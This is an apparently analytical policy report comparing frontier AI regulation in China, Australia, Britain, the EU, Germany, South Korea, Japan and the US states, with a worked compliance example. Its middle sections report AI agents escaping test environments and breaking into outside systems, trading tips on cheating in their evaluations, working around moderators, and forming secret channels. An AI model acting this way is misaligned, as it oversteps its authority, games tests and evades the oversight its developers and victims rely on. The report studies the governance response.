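The standard's 31 risks do not include helping to make a weapon, attacking a computer network or escaping human control. A model could pass every test in the standard and still be able to break into the British institute's simulated company. The duty to file applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It does not cover a company that uses a powerful model only internally, and it arguably does not cover one that only publishes a model's weights for download.

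### Frontier risks arrive as advice

The standard's early 2024 forerunner, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, briefly addressed these dangers and directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, it mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard requires no test for any of these.

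The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses frontier AI risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has reissued every September since 2024. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in that version a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In its preface, the committee says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. The British government has rarely stated this concern so plainly. The committee also calls innovation in AI the first priority.

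The Framework has no legal force, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). His claim is credible because the CAC guided the drafting and its own data and technology centre took part (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The CAC also decides whether a company's next chatbot may launch. Japanese ministries had similar leverage over Sumitomo Metals in 1965, but they do not have it over OpenAI.

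China also addresses AI risks through emergency planning. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and divide the response into the four phases China uses for natural disasters: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery.

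Zhang and colleagues argue that the first two phases still contain almost nothing to address the worst cases. They propose adding frontier safety policies, similar to the frameworks California requires, which specify in advance which safeguards dangerous abilities require. They want the regulator to demand such a policy, and tests for catastrophic risks, before it accepts a filing. They concede the plan relies partly on companies auditing themselves, which can lead to underreporting.

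Some Chinese laboratories have the beginnings of such policies. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, promising to research frontier risks and share the findings publicly. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that call for more safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a release. One red line is making it easier to acquire harmful biological agents.

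Chinese developers have published little about their safety work. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations, and a press report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks without releasing the results. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. This secrecy is not unique to China, since eight of the twenty companies that made the promise had broken it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the three best companies and a group that included Zhipu (under its international name, Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as the American companies xAI and Meta. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since reported, in autumn 2026,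 that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that Moonshot's Kimi model had new curbs on cyber offence, and that ByteDance had a new safety department.

| | Examples | If a company ignores it | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Interim Measures, labelling standard | The regulator can refuse a filing or suspend a service | No specific duty |
| Recommended standard | The 31 risks and pass marks | The filing will probably fail | No required test |
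| Guidance | Governance Framework, emergency guidelines | No penalty, but officials may ask why | Covered |
| Industry pledges | AI Safety Commitments | Nothing formal | Covered in general terms |
| Expert proposals | Red lines, compulsory frontier safety policies | Nothing | The main subject |

The legislature has not passed an AI law, though scholars have drafted several, but it amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. A 2026 draft standard would grade AI applications by risk, which could lay the groundwork for heavier filing or licensing duties, according to China Briefing.

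### Who sets the test and who can object

The deciding evidence in a filing is a score on a test that the company assembles to state specifications. An official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, part of the regulator's network of institutes, said the aim was to combine company self-assessment with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. His colleague Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, admitted that the testing was incomplete and still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports.

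The recipe came from 41 organisations, including state institutes, a research arm of the police ministry, Tsinghua and Peking universities, Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, but no consumer or campaign group. Contrary to what Joy Zhang heard, the scientists who know most about Chinese AI do help to write its rules, at least if their employer is among the 41. The arrangement is closer to a German standards committee without the unions and critics.

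Companies and scholars can also change a rule before it takes effect. The CAC's April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures would have required developers to guarantee that their training data and their models' output were true. After public comments, the final version asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and exempted AI that a company does not offer to the public. Objecting afterwards is much harder, since courts seldom overrule a central regulator. Outsiders also have little information, because the public list names services but omits their scores.

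State testers also disclose little. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated one model risk controllable, three low-risk, nine medium-risk and two high-risk, and most of the results were anonymous. One concern was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. A Chinese company choosing a model could not learn from these results which ones to avoid. The British institute, by contrast, named both OpenAI models that broke into its network.

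Officials' concern for their careers may also narrow what the reviews look for. Wang, Demeritt and Rothstein (2022), in *Carrying the black pot*, interviewed 36 officials and food businesses about food inspection, which China had formally reorganised around risk in 2002. Local inspectors' superiors still demanded zero tolerance and strict accountability, so the inspectors worried more about avoiding blame than about reducing danger. If the officials who review chatbots face similar pressure, they will look hardest for politically embarrassing answers that users could screenshot right away. Nobody seems to have studied whether this happens in AI reviews.

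### Officials and safety researchers

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and official documents apply it to risks ranging from subversive poetry to an AI that escapes control. Chinese safety researchers care mainly about risks like the latter. Concordia reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it said that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold.

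The two groups are not opposed. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, signed a 2024 international statement asking governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and Concordia wrote its red lines with a state-backed laboratory. Foreign ideas have also entered China through such contacts. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is an association linking existing institutions, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats as an example of international AI safety ideas taking a national form.

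Officials can reasonably say that fraud, false information and leaked personal data already harm people, and that tests for catastrophic risks have been less urgent because Chinese models have trailed American ones. The second argument gets weaker with each release. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 would exempt technology that is already public. The researchers have the better case here, but their proposal to add new tests to the filing would miss a model whose weights are online before any service launches.

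The older expectation that central agencies would require filing first and rely on experts who answer to the state was right about chatbots. It does not explain why the CAC checks a model's answers about history before launch but relies on pledges from the same companies to address its hacking ability. The Party's priorities explain the difference better than weak regulatory powers. The Party treats uncontrolled speech as a threat to its rule, but it wants powerful models to catch up with the United States. The CAC could add a cyberattack test to the filing, and central regulators have shown that they can act quickly. They restricted an open-source agent called OpenClaw in state bodies soon after it spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026.

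Those priorities can change without a new law. The 2024 document that first set pass marks for chatbots was technical guidance, and within 14 months the state had made it a national standard. TC260 could do the same with the Framework's pages on loss of control.

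## Australia and others: how governments answered the AI agent incidents of 2026

Governments usually write AI policy at different times and for different reasons, so two laws can differ for reasons that have little to do with national habit. In the summer of 2026, however, governments all received the same news. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from tests and broken into other people's computers. If national style matters, officials in different capitals should have responded differently to that news. If it doesn't, their responses should depend on something else, such as whether the computers were theirs.

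### Sixteen governments and one virus

Jasanoff and Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell University had used a similar method in the Comparative Covid Response project. They and their colleagues compared how 16 countries dealt with the virus, looking at public health, the economy and politics together rather than ranking countries by cases and deaths alone. They published an interim report in January 2021.

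A comparative study of Covid-19 responses sorted countries into three groups. In "control" countries, most clearly Taiwan, the state acted early and intrusively and most citizens went along. In "consensus" countries such as Germany, governments and experts bargained their way to measures that most people accepted, at least for a time. In "chaos" countries, chiefly the United States, people fought over the facts and over who had the authority to state them. The main finding was that a country's response depended heavily on how well its citizens and government had got on before the pandemic. Planning and scientific capacity counted for less than people had expected. The United States, for example, had ranked first in an international index of preparedness in 2019.

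The three groups partly describe the outcomes, so they cannot fully explain them. But the virus reached every country, so the researchers could compare reactions to roughly the same harm. The agent incidents of 2026 lack this advantage, because most governments only read about them, while Australia's found that an agent had been inside one of its own systems.

### What the agents did

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, lists four other platforms that they breached. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The British AI Security Institute also had an incident. According to OpenAI, the institute had given the agents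 internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards to see how they would behave in conditions closer to a real attack.

In early September Reuters uncovered an older case. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months on a largely dormant programming wiki, making more than 15,000 edits and exchanging tips on cheating in their evaluations. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that researchers then found traces of the same agents on more than 20 other websites, and that Reuters considered the behaviour closer to spam than to hacking.

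In all these cases, people had set the agents a task, and the agents took steps that nobody had intended. A wiki full of cheating tips is much less serious than a break-in, but in every case outsiders depended on the developer to tell them what had happened, and developers did not always do so promptly.

### Australia before it knew

The older research suggested that Australia would rely on existing laws and regulators and try persuasion first, and until July 2026 it did. In September 2024 the government published a voluntary safety standard and consulted on ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but it never enacted the guardrails. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and promised new rules only where they were needed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* calls this approach "proportionate, targeted and responsive". The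 plan also set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

This left nobody responsible for the dangers of a general-purpose model, though one regulator could handle AI in medical devices and another could handle AI in aircraft. The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* pointed out this gap before the incidents.

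In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, changed course and announced compulsory Australian AI Standards. On 15 July he set up an Office of AI in his department to design them and turn them into law. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* concluded that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation, and expected legislation early in 2027. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's description of the office, *Office of AI*, concentrates on copyright and on energy and water use in large data centres. On 20 July ministers added a list of consumer priorities, including a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies responsible for building in safety (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026).

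The decision to replace guidance with binding rules came a day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Australia did not learn of its own break-in until September. The decision therefore cannot have been a response to either.

### Eighty-four days

On 18 June an OpenAI model researching the cost of Australian public health care entered a restricted part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency concerned, on 10 September. The message went to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

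Albanese made the case public on 24 September and called it a hack. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compares his account with OpenAI's. OpenAI said the model had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records, and other parts of the same service offer statistics publicly.

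The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, conceded that the effect on government systems was minor. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that he still called both the access and the delay in reporting it "completely unacceptable". The delay was ministers' clearest grievance, because a government cannot check its servers for an intrusion it does not know about.

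The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, together with a plan for frontier AI. Albanese said he accepted all 18, but two of them only ask the government to consider a measure. One concerns compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents, and the other concerns criminal penalties for the worst breaches (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). Ministers have promised to legislate for compulsory reporting, but have only promised to consider criminal penalties.

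The plan adds frontier safety to the AI Standards legislation that Albanese had announced in July. It would put six duties on frontier AI companies that operate in Australia, including assessing risks, keeping models secure during development and use, publishing a safety framework, accepting independent evaluation and reporting incidents quickly. No bill exists yet, although some news sites reported that Australia had legislated.

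| | Decided by early December 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of the most advanced models that operate in Australia | How to identify them, for instance by a compute threshold |
| Incident reports | Compulsory and rapid | The deadline, and which incidents count |
| Evaluations | Independent | Who does them, when, and what follows a bad result |
| Regulator | A new one, working with the AI Safety Institute | Its exact powers and budget |
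| Penalties | "Significant" | The amounts, and whether any are criminal |
| Timing | A bill, which observers expect early in 2027 | The date of introduction and the start of the duties |

The table's empty cell on bad results will matter most. If an evaluation cannot delay a release, Australia would be roughly where Britain is, with better information but little power to act on it. Testing agents is also difficult. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* to the July incident argued that no single benchmark score can capture the danger, because it built up over a series of steps and would have looked different with other tools, more time or stronger safeguards.

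A new regulator with penalties seems unlike the regulators Grabosky and Braithwaite surveyed in the 1980s, who relied on patient persuasion. Braithwaite later argued with Ian Ayres, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), that regulators should begin with persuasion and move up to penalties when it fails. Australia's move from a voluntary standard to a statute could fit this pattern, but the theory rules out very little because it allows both persuasion and penalties. It also fits the dates badly, because ministers moved to binding rules before they knew that OpenAI had kept quiet.

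Australia's treatment of foreign technology companies is a better guide. A 2021 law pushed Google and Facebook to pay news publishers, and since December 2025 social media companies have faced fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 off their platforms. The regulators Grabosky and Braithwaite studied dealt mostly with domestic mines, factories and food producers. As in Japan, a government that is lenient with domestic industry may still legislate against foreign companies.

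EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, and that the government presents its safety rules as a way to build trust and attract investment. The data centre gives the Australian government some leverage over OpenAI that Japan's government lacks, but ministers could lose investment if they press the company too hard.

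### A statement in Westminster

Britain's AI minister gave Parliament his account of the incidents on 7 September, three days before OpenAI wrote to Australia. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own institute as the sources. He described the incidents fairly plainly, including agents that set up secret channels with one another and tried to get people to act for them. He added that every incident had arisen in testing or development, that some of the test environments had been badly configured, and that good existing security practice and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

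His main evidence came from the institute, which had found that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute had also investigated its own incident, published the results and tightened its controls. It was a very British arrangement for the expert body to examine its own mistake and for ministers to vouch for the outcome.

He announced mostly funding and advice, including £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that responds to incidents involving agents. The National Cyber Security Centre had issued guidance on agents in August, and more would follow. He imposed no new duty on developers.

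Narayan wrote in the statement that all the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards. If that is right, the weak point was the developers' ability to contain their own tests, and better defences for hospitals and ministries would not have been enough. Yet most of the spending he described went on defending potential victims. The Commons committee later listed containment among the gaps in British law.

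### Brussels asks questions and Berlin points to Brussels

On the same day, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who said that the Commission was taking the matter "very seriously" and pointed to its new powers.

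It has since used them step by step. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had sent requests for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Officials had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

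It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have doubted that the Act extends that far. The duty to report is also vague. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets the deadlines that Nolan cites, which are 15 days in general and two for the gravest cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, a library of software packages, and that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI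 had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report the next one.

Other countries' laws, including Japan's, have the same gap. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events either. Most lawmakers had in mind products already on sale, but the agents got out before anyone was selling them.

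Germany was mostly a spectator, since Cornelißen places the wiki in Graz, Austria, though many newspapers called it German. Germany's domestic intelligence service and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) warned about powerful AI on 3 August, as ntv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026) reports. In September the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, demanded more safety from AI companies, and in October the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, criticised them for lax security.

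The government gave its fullest answer in replies to questions from members of parliament, which Hesse (2026) summarises in *Bundesregierung*. It said that the BSI had examined the Hugging Face incident and that it would expand the new safety institute and develop common standards and reliable test methods. It also referred members to the European rules. It did not plan its own report on the overall risk of generative AI. It was also preparing a contract worth up to €250 million for "secure and sovereign" AI platforms. The trust in standards is recognisably German, though the government has few other options because it has passed its powers over models to Brussels.

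### Seoul, Tokyo and Washington

Going by the dates 안 gives, only one of South Korea's AI security bills, the 3 August bill on high-risk models, came late enough to be a response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Kim Hyun's bill on agents' permissions and outside connections closely matches what went wrong, but Kim introduced it on 25 June, almost four weeks before the disclosure. Another member's bill, on security checks for AI in public bodies, is dated 21 July, the day of the disclosure.

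Japan's bill outline of 18 November covers AI that could cause serious disruption through unexpected behaviour, which fits the agents in the summer's incidents. However, the reasons on record for the bill are uncooperative companies and people using AI to mount cyberattacks. The incidents may have sped up the bill, but the evidence does not settle whether they did.

The developers and Hugging Face were based in the United States, where the federal government's main response was the voluntary Accord of 29 September. After the July disclosure, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask whether there were other cases. According to Nolan, the company refused to answer, although it sent a report to the European Commission. A state legislator in New York asked whether this proved the need for compulsory rules, and it is fairly good evidence for them.

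American officials did not investigate the Hugging Face break-in in public. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. It limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them a few days in its offices. David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for continued access. The British institute depends on goodwill in the same way.

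| | Date in 2026 | Framing | Evidence cited | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25 June, before the news | Faults and security risks when agents connect to outside systems | None from the incidents | Bill on agents' permissions |
| United Kingdom | 7 September | Failures of containment in tests | The institute's tests and its inquiry into itself | Funding and security guidance |
| EU | 7 September to December | Possible breach of developers' duties | Incident report and replies to formal requests | AI Act powers, perhaps formal investigations |
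| United States | 29 September | Companies' control over their models | Companies' disclosures and outsiders they invited | Voluntary accord, lawsuits |
| Germany | August to October | Growing cyber threat | The BSI's assessment | Standards, safety institute, reference to EU law |
| Japan | 28 October to 27 November | Cyberattacks and uncooperative companies | Company hearings and unanswered inquiries | Bill with duties, orders and penalties |
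| Australia | 10 November | Agents acting beyond instructions, and late notice | Government review of the Medicare case | New regulator and bill |

### Habit and injury

Whether a country was a victim explains less of its government's response than one might expect. Australia had already chosen binding rules, Japan moved towards penalties for its own reasons, and the country where Hugging Face is based settled for a voluntary accord. The Medicare case probably did change the contents of the Australian bill. In July the government was talking mostly about data centres, copyright and consumers. By November, two months after OpenAI's message, it wanted a safety regulator and compulsory reports, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, was explaining why reporting had to happen "immediately".

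National style explains more, mainly the form of the answers. The British government relied on its institute, the Commission wrote formal letters under a statute, German ministers talked about standards, and Japanese officials designed a process that escalates from recommendation to order to fine. In each place, officials produced the kind of evidence and instrument that the earlier record suggests. The exceptions are Australia, which departed from its old record, and the American accord, which departs from the legalism around it.

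A more mundane explanation for the same pattern is that officials in an emergency use the tools they already have. The AI Office had just acquired its powers and would probably have used them whatever Europeans believe about expertise, and Britain had a laboratory but no statute to use. Over a few months, inertia and national style predict the same responses. They would predict different ones only if a government had to build something new, and so far only Australia and Japan are doing that. Japan's design resembles its past approach, but Australia's does not look much like its own.

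Only one of the seven governments, Australia's, had found an agent in its own systems, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of that incident from Australia's other particular features, such as having no frontier developer to protect. The seven also did not react independently. The July advice on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, refers readers to guidance that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, had issued jointly. Japanese and Australian drafters can read each other's plans and California's law.

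The period is also short. Less than five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December, and governments have mostly produced announcements in that time. The pandemic researchers had about a year, and even that was early. Germany was widely admired for its handling of Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, but by the end of the following winter its death toll was more than five times as high.

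## What one frontier model must show in each country

Few of the measures governments announced after the agent incidents will be in force by January 2027, so a developer releasing a model that month will mostly have to follow older rules. The easiest way to see how those rules differ is to apply them all to one model.

A hypothetical developer in Toronto earned $1 billion in 2026. It trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it on 20 January 2027, as a chatbot and as an agent, in the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, California, New York and China. The company is foreign in all of these places and has signed the EU's Code of Practice but not the White House Accord.

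### Before the launch

The company has to start with China, where reviewing a filing usually takes three to six months. A Chinese subsidiary or partner therefore has to submit the test questions, scores and keyword library by October 2026. The leading American developers avoid this by not offering their chatbots in mainland China.

In the EU, the model crosses the threshold of 10^25 FLOP a twentieth of the way through its training run. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that the model will. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets the remaining deadlines. The company must finish its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying, and no later than 6 January, two weeks before launch. It must send the AI Office the full text within five business days. The Model Report is due on launch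 day, but if the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report then and the full one by 10 February.

Besides reporting test results, a company must use its Framework to justify the level of risk it accepts, estimate when it will have a more dangerous model than any it has now, and explain whether governments have any say in its release decisions. Its Model Report must include any reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for using none. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, so developers should consider current trends when they identify risks that science cannot yet fully assess.

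New York requires a step that California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. A private company must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the penalty for not filing as $1,000 a day, a very small sum for a company of this size.

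After that, New York requires nearly the same published documents and confidential summaries as California. Both laws list the same ten subjects for the framework in the same order. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A framework written for New York should therefore also satisfy California.

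It is less clear whether California's law covers a company in Toronto. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express limit and may apply to developers elsewhere, so a careful lawyer would tell the company to comply.

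In South Korea, the model's training compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP meets the compute condition of Article 32, but the company could still dispute whether the model meets the other two conditions. If it loses, it must send the science minister the results of its safety work. Its revenue is above 1 trillion won, so it also needs a local representative if it has no office in the country. The ministry's promise not to impose fines could expire on 22 January, two days after the launch.

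The company has nothing to file in Britain or Japan, though the AI Security Institute would probably ask to test the model.

| | Trigger at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | What the company must show | Who judges it | Deadline for reporting an AI incident | Change at 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, including Germany | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluations, Framework, Model Report | AI Office, without delaying the launch | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | None |
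| United Kingdom | None | Nothing; a government test if the company agrees | AI Security Institute, without powers | None | None |
| Japan | Doing AI business | Cooperation, but no set document | Government, without penalties | None | None |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 FLOP and two further conditions | Results of risk assessment, risk reduction and accident monitoring | Science ministry | No fixed period | Article 32 no longer applies; labels and local representative remain |
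| California | More than 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million adds duties | Published framework and transparency report, regular confidential summaries | Nobody approves them; the attorney general can sue | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All these duties fall away |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services reviews; the attorney general can sue | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All these duties fall away |
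| China | A chatbot open to the public | Scores on tests that meet state specifications | Internet regulator, before launch | Prompt report of illegal output, no fixed period | None |

### The same company with a quarter of the compute

If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only California, New York and South Korea would treat it differently. California and New York would not require a framework, transparency report, quarterly summary or incident report, and New York would not require the disclosure statement. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models voluntarily, but only if they also have a model above the threshold, so that clause would not apply here.

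In South Korea, the company would still have to label AI output and appoint a representative, because neither duty depends on compute. In the EU, the model would still be at five times the compute threshold for presuming systemic risk, though that presumption would be easier to contest for a smaller model.

This makes the American and Korean rules easier to avoid. A developer could stop training just short of 10^26 FLOP. The state laws partly prevent this by also counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. If the company used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train its smaller model and another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, it would be a frontier developer.

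Revenue matters less than compute. If the company had earned $400 million and trained the larger model, California and New York would still require incident reports and a short transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They would not require a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks. The EU has no revenue threshold, although small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways.

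### When something goes wrong

The EU's Code has the most detailed timetable for incidents. A signatory must send the AI Office a first report within:

- two days of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company;
- ten days of a death;
- fifteen days of serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

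The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that have not signed the Code have no reporting deadline fixed in days.

Suppose that in March 2027 the Toronto company's agent, while comparing the prices of medical supplies, gets into a hospital's computers and copies internal files. Nobody is hurt. If the breach counts as serious, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. It probably has nothing to report in California or New York, because both use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, which New York copied from California. The other four governments set no fixed deadline for reporting such a break-in to them.

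If the agent also disables the hospital's booking system and a patient dies as a result, New York requires a report within 72 hours, the EU within ten days (two if the disruption was serious and irreversible), and California within 15 days. If other patients were in imminent danger, both states would require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU therefore has the shortest deadline for reporting a break-in without victims, New York usually has the shortest for a death, and California can have the longest for either.

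General laws on data protection and network security have their own deadlines. British and EU law usually gives an organisation 72 hours to report a leak of personal data, and since November 2025 China has required most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours. These duties generally fall on whoever runs the network, in this case the hospital, which may not know that an agent has been inside. The people running Australia's Medicare portal did not know for 84 days that an agent had been inside it.

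### Similar duties, different proof

National rules are converging, but much faster in what they require than in what they accept as proof. The EU, South Korea, California and New York all require the developer of the larger model to assess its most serious risks, reduce them and prepare for accidents, and Australia plans similar duties. Triggers are also becoming more similar, and California, New York and South Korea all use 10^26 FLOP. However, the EU's threshold is ten times lower, China's rule does not depend on compute, and Japan has not decided how to measure the models its bill would cover.

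The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law. Neither body has to follow the other.

Much of the convergence in duties seems to come from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. The legislatures of California and New York both noted that the main developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that some developers disclosed too little. Both then made the frameworks mandatory. Regulators who start from the same company documents will write similar rules even if their national traditions differ.

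If the company's own tests find that the larger model can break into a well-defended network without help, what it must show differs by country. In the EU, the company must explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what safeguards it has added. In California and New York, it publishes a summary of the finding, which anyone can compare with the company's framework, and breaking that framework is a violation. In South Korea, the company includes the finding in its results for the minister. The British institute would want to run the test itself. In Japan, officials would learn of the finding only if they asked or the company volunteered it. In China, the tests for a filing do not cover hacking.

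None of the seven jurisdictions will require an outside audit in January 2027, though Illinois will from 2028. The EU comes closest, because signatories of its Code of Practice must justify not using outside evaluators. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, although the Code's objectives state that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

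The American state laws leave the quality of the evidence to the company. An analysis for the California State Assembly found that the state's law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", and the legislature dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits. New York state senator Gounardes has introduced a bill on outside verification of companies' compliance and, in May 2026, another on minimum standards for their frameworks. The section on frameworks contained no such standards in October, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

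Of the seven, only China has a technical standard that in practice determines whether a chatbot can launch, since the EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet.

### Scoring the laws on paper

The Global Index on Responsible AI ranks 135 countries and jurisdictions, and the Government AI Readiness Index ranks 195 governments. Both include broad national conditions, such as civil-society participation or data infrastructure, so a developer can't use them to find out what to file. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the legal question. It describes policy as of 15 August 2026 in China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

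Under their method, an evaluator first lists all the official laws, strategies, budgets and guidelines that a government had adopted by a fixed date. This "policy portfolio" prevents anyone from judging a country by its most flattering document. The evaluator then works through 25 criteria in five categories:

1. AI risk governance and safety
2. Effectiveness and feasibility
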